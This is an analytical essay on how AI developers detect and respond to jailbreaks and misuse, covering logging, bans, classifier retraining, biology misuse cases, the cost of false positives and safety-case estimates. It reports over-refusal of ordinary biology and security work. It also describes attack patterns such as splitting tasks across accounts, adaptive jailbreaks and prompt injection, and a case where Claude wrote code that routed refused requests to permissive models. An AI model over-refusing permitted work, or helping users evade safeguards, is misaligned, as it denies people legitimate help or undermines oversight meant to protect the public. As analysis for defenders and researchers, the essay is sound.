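An attacker who runs into refusals during a long task gives the developer chances to notice, and Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depends partly on catching attackers this way. In its June statement on the suspension, Anthropic said its monitoring was meant to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks", but it didn't say how quickly.

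To catch misuse after a jailbreak works, the developer has to log the conversation, flag it for review, find the attacker's other accounts and ban them all. It then has to retrain its classifiers to block the method, and warn governments and any other developers whose models the attacker might try next. If the attacker gets what they need before being banned, the later steps may protect other people but not that attacker's victims.

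### Thirty days of logs

Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations with Claude, but some business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept neither prompts nor answers. From 9 June 2026, these customers had to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, or run an espionage campaign made up of ordinary-looking steps.

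By default, nobody at Anthropic can read stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open any that are flagged. The company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Logs also let a developer search for people who used a jailbreak before it was reported. But if the report comes 45 days after the first use, a business customer's unflagged traffic from the first 15 of those days is already gone.

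Logs help catch misuse only if a person or program reviews them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's monitors sampled just 0.2% of one kind of internal traffic, and that several serious cyber incidents occurred in that kind of traffic. Those monitors look for misbehaving models, so the figure doesn't apply to customer traffic.

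The risk report also disclosed a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with this access at roughly 50,000. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording their flags, so reviewers had no flags to check. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the problem, but it could still search the transcripts it had kept, using a newer model as a filter. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding red-teaming, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

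### Linking accounts and banning them

Suppose each exchange in an attack has an independent chance $q$ of drawing the developer's attention. After $n$ exchanges, the chance that the developer has noticed is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, an attacker who needs one answer gets caught 1% of the time, and one who needs 300 gets caught 95% of the time. If the second attacker spreads the work over 30 accounts, with ten exchanges on each, the developer has about a 10% chance of catching any given account. On average, it would catch about three accounts and leave 27 running, unless it could tell that the accounts belonged to the same attacker.

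Attackers do split their work like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian actor who built malware using free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller sessions. Providers can detect such accounts through shared infrastructure. In another case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a group of banned accounts had used.

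A developer can act fast once it knows about an intruder, but noticing the intruder can take much longer. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is reports that they had access for about two weeks and that Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so readers can learn little from them about how many dangerous users it stopped.

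A ban delays an attacker for as long as it takes to get another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring that delay directly. In its hypothetical evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts but get a time penalty whenever the developer would have banned them. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. If a group can buy new accounts in bulk from a reseller, the penalty may be very small.

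### Retraining a filter on a new attack

Banning an account leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else who knows it. The idea of fixing jailbreaks as they appear, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can beat, comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They tested whether a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing very few examples:

1. They took six known types of jailbreak, including coded requests and conversations that drift gradually towards a forbidden topic.
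2. For each type, they gave a language model a successful example and had it write 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. They retrained a classifier that reads prompts on these attacks, along with harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it wouldn't refuse more often than before.
4. They tested it on new attacks of the same types, and on modified versions it hadn't seen.

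With one example of each type of attack, the method cut the success rate of those types by 99.6% on average, and of modified versions by 93.6%. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added the full set of generated attacks.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers chose the modifications in advance, so nobody was searching for new gaps in the retrained classifier, and they warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. If a jailbreak also evades the offline monitors, the developer has no examples of it to train on.

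Real repairs have taken longer than the experiment might suggest. Anthropic had a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique ready within 19 days of Amazon's call to officials. Some of that time went to reviewing the evidence with the government and testing the fix, so the retraining itself may have been much quicker, but a live product isn't protected until the whole process is finished. Clymer and colleagues assume in their example that the developer updates its models every 24 hours. This repair was far slower, and so was the August rewrite of the biology classifier, which took several weeks.

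Anthropic's HackerOne programme and its round-the-clock monitoring of reporting channels should shorten the time before it starts fixing a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but this promise doesn't cover when the work will be finished.

Bounties give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it, but a criminal may earn more by using or selling it. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker could afford. This would help against lone individuals but do little against a state that found its own jailbreak and kept it secret.

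### Five cases of biology research

Anthropic published its most detailed record of detected misuse on 10 September 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) focuses on the record's five cases of research that could support biological weapons. All five involved users who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The company stressed that these users were working scientists and that it wasn't claiming they meant harm.

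| Research | How Anthropic noticed | How long it ran | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application | Not published, but access resumed within days of the bans | Banned the accounts, helped take down relay networks, told other AI companies and governments |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Not published | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Banned the user |
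| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Not published | About an hour for a full grant application, on a reseller's account active for days | Banned the account |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Not published | Not published | Banned the account in May 2026 for evading regional limits |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Not published | Not published, but the work included quarterly reports | Banned the user in May 2026 for breaking the regional policy |

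The chikungunya case is the only one in which Anthropic explains what led to the investigation. In that case, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. This suggests that blocked requests can be useful warnings, but it is weak evidence that monitoring would catch a successful jailbreak, because a successful jailbreak may not trigger a classifier at all.

The other cases don't fill that gap. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons. The failures were therefore in the rules for what to block or in the checks on who was using the model.

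The chikungunya case also shows that a ban may achieve little against an organised group. The researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Within weeks of the bans, the platform's operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to continue developing it. The operator also changed the platform so that biology prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya project that emphasised the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

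Warning other developers matters because a ban at one company may just move the work to another, and neither company can see the whole project from its own logs. Anthropic shared its findings with the AI companies affected. It has also promised to warn the US government about significant patterns of misuse as well as jailbreaks, and officials will be able to test the new safeguards it builds in response.

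The five cases were only examples. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

In its investigations from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

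Other companies' records have the same limitation. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI, which uses automated systems and human reviewers to check chats, had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that misused its services. In 2026, Google published a tracker of attempts to copy its models in this way. Anthropic believed that no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons, so there is nothing to compare the five cases with.

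### Customers whose logs the developer can't read

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's retention rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. About two weeks later, Anthropic softened its own rule, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a reversal.

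Both companies now plan to have software look for patterns across a customer's requests without their own staff reading them. They differ mainly in who is told about a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company will receive the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. Anthropic expected that system to be ready later in the autumn, and until then eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

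Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen keys against the companies that owned the keys, and that it caught several of these attackers only by looking across many requests. But if the customer is the attacker, or a reseller that doesn't want to lose business, the warning goes to the wrong person. The chikungunya platform hid its content with a zero-retention service, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. Anthropic can reduce this risk by being strict about who is eligible, since a large bank is much less likely than an unknown reseller to hide an attack.

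These arrangements also make safeguards harder to repair. Peng and colleagues needed at least one example of each attack to retrain their classifier. A signal that gives only the type and severity of misuse doesn't include an example, so OpenAI would have to ask the customer for the text or reproduce the jailbreak on its own.

### Long operations and single answers

Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when an attacker has to keep using a jailbroken model for a long time. Many cyber operations require this. In one case that Anthropic disrupted, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the developer had noticed after three days, it could have prevented most of those attacks.

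The first victims would still have suffered. Members of the same group went from first access to mass data theft within hours at one software company, and from a single stolen token to full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Suppose a group attacks one new organisation a day for 30 days, and the developer needs five days to find and ban it. The ban comes too late for five organisations and protects 25. To protect the first five, the developer would have to catch the first attack in progress, which requires automated monitoring that can block an account without waiting for a person.

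If the attacker needs only one answer, a ban five days later comes too late, because the developer can't recall an exploit, a design or a list of instructions. Even software that Claude helped to write over months can keep working after the account is banned. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

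Biological misuse can be slow or quick. When Anthropic assessed the eleven months without classifiers, it reasoned that meaningful help towards a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges, giving monitoring time to catch it. But an expert who is stuck on one step may need only an afternoon. The orthopoxvirus grant application, with a hypothesis and an experimental design, took about an hour. With such users, the developer has to decide whether to help before the model answers. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

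## What strong blocking costs legitimate users

A developer that has to decide whether to block a request before the model answers will sometimes turn away people who mean no harm. A classifier with a lower blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless exchanges.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Dangerous requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $h$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocked requests that are harmful is then

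$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of blocked requests are harmful. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer can't simply ban everyone who triggers a classifier. Counting how often each user is blocked may not help much, because a virologist's legitimate work could trigger it every working day.

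A simple model gives an idea of what a stricter threshold costs. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. If the threshold is $\theta$ standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, then

$$f = 1 - \Phi(\theta), \qquad 1 - h = \Phi(\theta - d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The example above corresponds to $d \approx 5.4$ and $\theta \approx 3.1$. Lowering $\theta$ to 2.3 cuts the share of missed attacks from 1% to 0.1%, but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Out of 10 million requests, the classifier now blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones in order to stop roughly one more harmful one.

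That could be worth it if the one request might lead to an epidemic, but not if it would produce a textbook hacking exercise. A better classifier moves the two curves further apart. With $d \approx 6.2$, the developer could miss only 0.1% of attacks while blocking 0.1% of harmless requests.

### From weapons classifiers to Fable 5

The practical version of Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic measured refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to rule out chance.

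The second generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and added only about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, but the size of the drop is approximate because the two rates come from different models and different traffic.

These classifiers focused on weapons, which few customers ask about. Fable 5's classifiers cover subjects that come up much more often in ordinary work, and at launch they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Even a low false-positive rate per exchange can produce a session rate that high. If each exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, a session with 50 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results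 and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The rates also differ widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects independent test results from June 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards were triggered on about 35% of tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

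Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The safeguards would therefore be hardly noticeable to most customers but might make the model useless to a chemist.

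The higher GPQA score is closer to what people get in Anthropic's apps, and the lower one is closer to what a program gets through the API without a fallback. But the fallback has drawbacks. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request can trigger the classifier again once they do. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. These include biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything.

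### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has changed Fable's classifiers several times since launch.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| July | New classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September, Fable 5.1 | More precise cyber classifiers, and permission to look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
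| November, Fable 5.2 | Further refinement | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40% |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the figures for Fable 5.2 come from early testing. If the reductions can be multiplied together, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before September, and about a tenth as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the reductions on different mixes of products.

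Fable 5.1 also let outsiders directly compare the same model with and without the public safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% without them and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with them. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. But *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. They cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance.

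On those figures, false positives lower the model's score by about 8%. The size of the loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. The loss may also be smaller in the released product, since Anthropic's explanation refers to earlier safeguards.

Falling back to an older model can also make users less safe. Gray Swan tested how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the material a model reads. In the test with the stronger attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a weaker model, and paddo notes that every successful attack was against that model's answers. None of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 was compromised. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the weaker model, because the requests that triggered the fallback may have been more dangerous. Still, a company that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to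 these attacks would sometimes get less protection than it expected.

### Biologists and security teams

Complaints began within a day of Fable 5's launch. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions and that the same problem had annoyed security researchers after earlier releases.

The blocking hurt biologists the most. The August update helped people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam, but it left most professional research blocked. In December, Anthropic still advised against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because they block a large fraction of questions on virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design.

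Anthropic explains why dangerous research is hard to separate from legitimate research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. One of the five cases of concerning research that Anthropic later published also involved molecules based on animal venoms. A classifier that blocked all research on such molecules would have stopped that user, but it would also have stopped researchers looking for drugs like captopril.

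Defenders also complain that blocking can help the attacker. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company's security team turned to a Chinese open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms that the team used GLM 5.2 for its investigation. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify incident response and malware analysis as benign, so by that standard, refusing to help with such an investigation is a false positive.

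A classifier that overblocks could weaken defence by stopping a larger share of defenders than of determined attackers. An attacker can spend days rewording a request or use a model with no safeguards. A security team in the middle of an incident has less time, and its employer may not allow it to use an unapproved model or try to jailbreak an approved one.

How much defenders lose depends on how much better the blocked model is than the one they get instead. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Pogorelec also reports a claim by an unnamed security firm that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found. Access to Mythos is therefore a considerable advantage. But since Fable 5.1, defenders lose mainly the model's help with penetration tests, exploits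 and software whose source code they don't have.

Some defensive work was never much affected. The software security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing known vulnerabilities and found no safety refusals. This fits Anthropic's rules, which allow people to repair known flaws. The result also suggests that the most striking screenshots of refusals are poor evidence of how often refusals happen.

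### What users would have had otherwise

Anthropic replies that it could not offer the model without the wide margin. It said it had accepted more false positives "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". When it launched Fable 5.2, it again said that the safeguards allowed it to offer the model to everyone.

If the alternative was withholding Fable 5, the reply is convincing. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 had roughly the same help as the day before the launch, while programmers, lawyers and physicists had a better model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the filters sensitive and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was acting consistently with its stated views.

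The reply weakens over time. Avoiding a delay of weeks or months justifies a crude biology filter in June, but six months later the company has had the time it said it needed. Any remaining blocks must then be justified on the grounds that the specific requests are too dangerous to answer for someone Anthropic hasn't vetted, which may well be true for virology but is much less plausible for a formal proof.

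Making safeguards visible can lead to more legitimate requests being blocked. At launch, Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's help with building rival frontier models, then apologised and made those limits visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Attackers can use a notice that a request has been blocked to work out which wording to change. Anthropic warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. Those extra false positives are worth accepting, because customers who can't tell when a safeguard has changed an answer have reason to distrust every answer.

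### Does commercial pressure narrow the margin?

Every false positive gives a paying customer a reason to try a competitor, while a missed attack mostly harms other people. A company might therefore loosen its safeguards gradually, and some of the record fits that expectation. Anthropic allowed source-code scanning on Opus 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes that decision as addressing some of the complaints about Fable. Anthropic later presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

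A fall in blocks can have three causes, though. In the bell-curve model, the developer can raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or separate the curves better, which doesn't necessarily let more through. The developer can also redefine what the classifier should block, as Anthropic did when it permitted searches for software flaws. Anthropic said this change accounted for part of the 60% drop in cyber false positives, so greater precision can't explain the whole drop.

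Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker under the same conditions, which is the best evidence that its safeguards didn't get weaker. Even with the wider safety margin Anthropic chose for Fable 5.1, the classifier could produce fewer false positives if it has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

There is less evidence for the other updates. After the August biology update, Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no rate of missed requests to compare with the 85% drop in fallbacks. It also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Both statements may be true, but customers who can tell from experience whether false positives have fallen can't tell whether the safeguards now miss more attacks.

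Commercial pressure can also push companies toward stricter blocking. After the June suspension, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier. A company that has already lost its main product to a suspension may find a few more false positives preferable to losing it again.

Biology is the clearest case in which the margin has stayed wide despite an obvious market. Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet Fable still isn't suitable for drug development. Vetted access probably makes the wide margin easier to keep, because Anthropic can sell Mythos to pharmaceutical companies without loosening the public safeguards. Small laboratories and independent researchers who can't pass the vetting are less valuable customers, so Anthropic is under less pressure to narrow the margin for them.

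## What robustness testing would have to show

Developers use red-teaming to estimate how many attacks their safeguards miss, but they can't decide whether to release a model based only on a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours". Someone also has to estimate how much harm attackers could do if jailbreaks are that hard to find.

A safety case is meant to make that connection. Shah and colleagues, using a definition from a British defence standard, describe it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote the most detailed public example for jailbreak safeguards. It covers a hypothetical AI assistant that has dangerous capabilities and is offered through an API.

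### From red-team hours to expected harm

The example defends a single claim: with its safeguards on, the assistant adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm. The developer chooses the amount in advance, for instance as deaths or financial damage per year. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Threat specialists pick a route to large-scale harm and write a set of requests that someone following it would make.
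2. Red-teamers try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil these requests. They may reword them, split them up and take them in any order, and they may use whatever a real attacker could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards.
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It adds a time penalty for each account ban, then extrapolates the curves.
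4. Specialists estimate how many people attempt this kind of harm each year, how long they keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed with no assistant and with an unguarded one.
5. A mathematical model combines all this into the expected harm with safeguards on.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below the limit. It keeps red-teaming after release, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the forecast rises too high.

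The attackers in this case are novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. A successful case would therefore not show whether the safeguards could stop a state or a professional criminal group.

The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a success, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ with no assistant, using a curve $p_{\text{none}}$, and again with the safeguarded assistant, using $p_{\text{post}}$. The difference is the harm that the release adds:

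$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Nobody can measure $p_{\text{post}}$ directly, so the developer derives it from the curve for an unguarded assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of requests that an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes per unit of time, and $E(r)$, which comes from the red team, is the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. An attacker who gets $r$ answers despite the safeguards has got as far as one who gets $r$ answers from an unguarded assistant, but has taken $E(r)$ longer.

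### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Of these, 60% give up after 20 working days, 30% after 60 and 10% after 180. Without an assistant, the chance of success after $t$ days is $(t/1800)^2$. An unguarded assistant makes the work three times as fast, so the chance becomes $(t/600)^2$. The attacker makes four requests per eight-hour day, and red-teamers need two hours to get each one past the safeguards. Every day of useful work then requires another day of evasion, so the chance of success with safeguards is $p_{\text{post}}(t) = (t/1200)^2$.

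| Situation | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 14 | 0 |
| Unguarded assistant | 127 | 113 |
| Safeguards that cost two hours per request | 32 | 18 |
| Safeguards with a universal jailbreak that takes each attacker five days to find | 114 | 100 |

If the developer had set its limit at ten added deaths, these safeguards would fail. They would pass if evasion took about 2.6 hours per request instead of two. At four hours per request, the assistant would add no deaths, because an attacker would do just as well without it.

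The last row shows why the time to a first jailbreak can be misleading. Five days of searching is 40 hours, as long as an attacker would otherwise spend on 20 requests. After that, each request takes no extra time, and the safeguards prevent little of the harm. If someone published the jailbreak, other attackers wouldn't need the five days of searching either.

The absolute figures depend on guesses. If there were ten times as many attempts, the safeguards would allow about 180 added deaths instead of 18. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they list only expert assessment as evidence for several important claims. Comparisons are less sensitive to these guesses. In this example, the safeguards remove about 84% of the harm that an unguarded assistant would add, whatever the number of attempts or deaths.

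The model also rests on six simplifying assumptions. One is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant, only more slowly. Another is that the assistant helps them only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers.

### Testing the estimate after release

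Far more people can attack a model after its release than before, so the pre-release curves may soon be out of date. The developer in the example keeps paying a red team, which can include bug bounty participants, to spend months searching for jailbreaks and watching for ones that other people share. If the red team starts fulfilling requests faster, the developer recalculates the expected harm.

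To check whether repairing safeguards within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all of them. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to rise above the limit, because attackers still needed a long time to finish their projects. The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as capable as an unguarded one. This is now close to realistic for strong models, although it looked pessimistic in 2025, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks reduce these models' accuracy very little. The simulation also assumes that no more people try after hearing about a jailbreak, which seems optimistic.

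Anthropic's 19-day repair of Fable 5 would have met the one-month deadline. But Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks, such as a break-in that a model can complete in less than a day, as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a developer can't rely on later repairs to justify releasing a model with strong hacking skills.

### Google DeepMind's and AISI's versions

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use red-teaming to test the safety case itself. After writing the case, a developer picks out an assumption it depends on and has testers look for situations where the assumption fails. For example, the case might assume that the classifiers detect every attempt to get help with a certain stage of making a biological weapon. If testers find an exception, the developer decides whether the case still holds or the safeguards need more work.

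This approach doesn't require guessing how many terrorists there are. But it has no natural stopping point, because a search that finds no exception may have been too short. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning such tests into a number that settles a release decision are "underdeveloped".

AISI offers a procedure that could accommodate either approach. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, asks developers to take five steps:

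1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep bad actors off the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, with third parties either producing it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and share the reasoning with outsiders, if necessary in redacted form.

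The four categories of cyber use that Anthropic published for Fable 5 partly complete the first step. A full requirement would also state how often the safeguards may fail and against whom. AISI leaves developers to set that threshold. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, follows the same five steps and shows how a developer could calculate the threshold.

### What failed attacks prove

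Most of the published evidence consists of attacks that failed. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A clean test rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that it can't rule out is given by

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

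If testers find no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, or 30 in 10,000 hours of attack. It could also be zero, and testers couldn't tell which from this result. For a popular product, 10,000 hours is not much, since 1,000 people would reach it by spending ten hours each. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of jailbreaks found in those 10,000 hours is below 0.1, testers would need to work 300,000 hours without finding one. That is a year's work for about 150 people, and would cost $60 million at $200 an hour.

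The table applies the rule to four of Anthropic's tests. The last column shows how likely each clean result would have been if the safeguards were no better than those in the public demonstration of February 2025. Participants in that demonstration found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours.

| Clean hours | Highest average number of finds in 10,000 hours that the test can't rule out | Chance of a clean result at one find per 3,700 hours |
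|---|---|---|
| 74 (Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs) | About 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 (Opus 4.8, public bounty) | 30 | 76% |
| 1,700 (second-generation classifiers) | 18 | 63% |
| 3,000 (prototype classifiers) | 10 | 44% |
| 300,000 (hypothetical) | 0.1 | Almost zero |

None of the four real tests could have shown with any confidence that its safeguards were stronger than the ones that were broken. The comparison is rough because the tests had different rules and a rate based on a single jailbreak is very uncertain.

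The calculation also assumes that testers are as skilled as attackers, that the rate stays constant and that the system doesn't change. Each of these tends to fail in practice.

Attackers differ in skill. If only one experienced attacker in 50 could ever find a particular jailbreak, a team of 20 would have a 67% chance of including no one who could find it, and more hours from the same 20 people wouldn't help.

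The rate can rise because people learn from their failures. In the 2025 demonstration, all four passes came in the last two days, so a test that ended on the fifth day would have recorded none. If passes had been equally likely at any time during the week, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been $(2/7)^4$, or about 0.7%.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an outside test, also suggests that attacks work better when they adapt. It tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's answers. Hours of testing with fixed prompts are therefore weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against someone who adapts.

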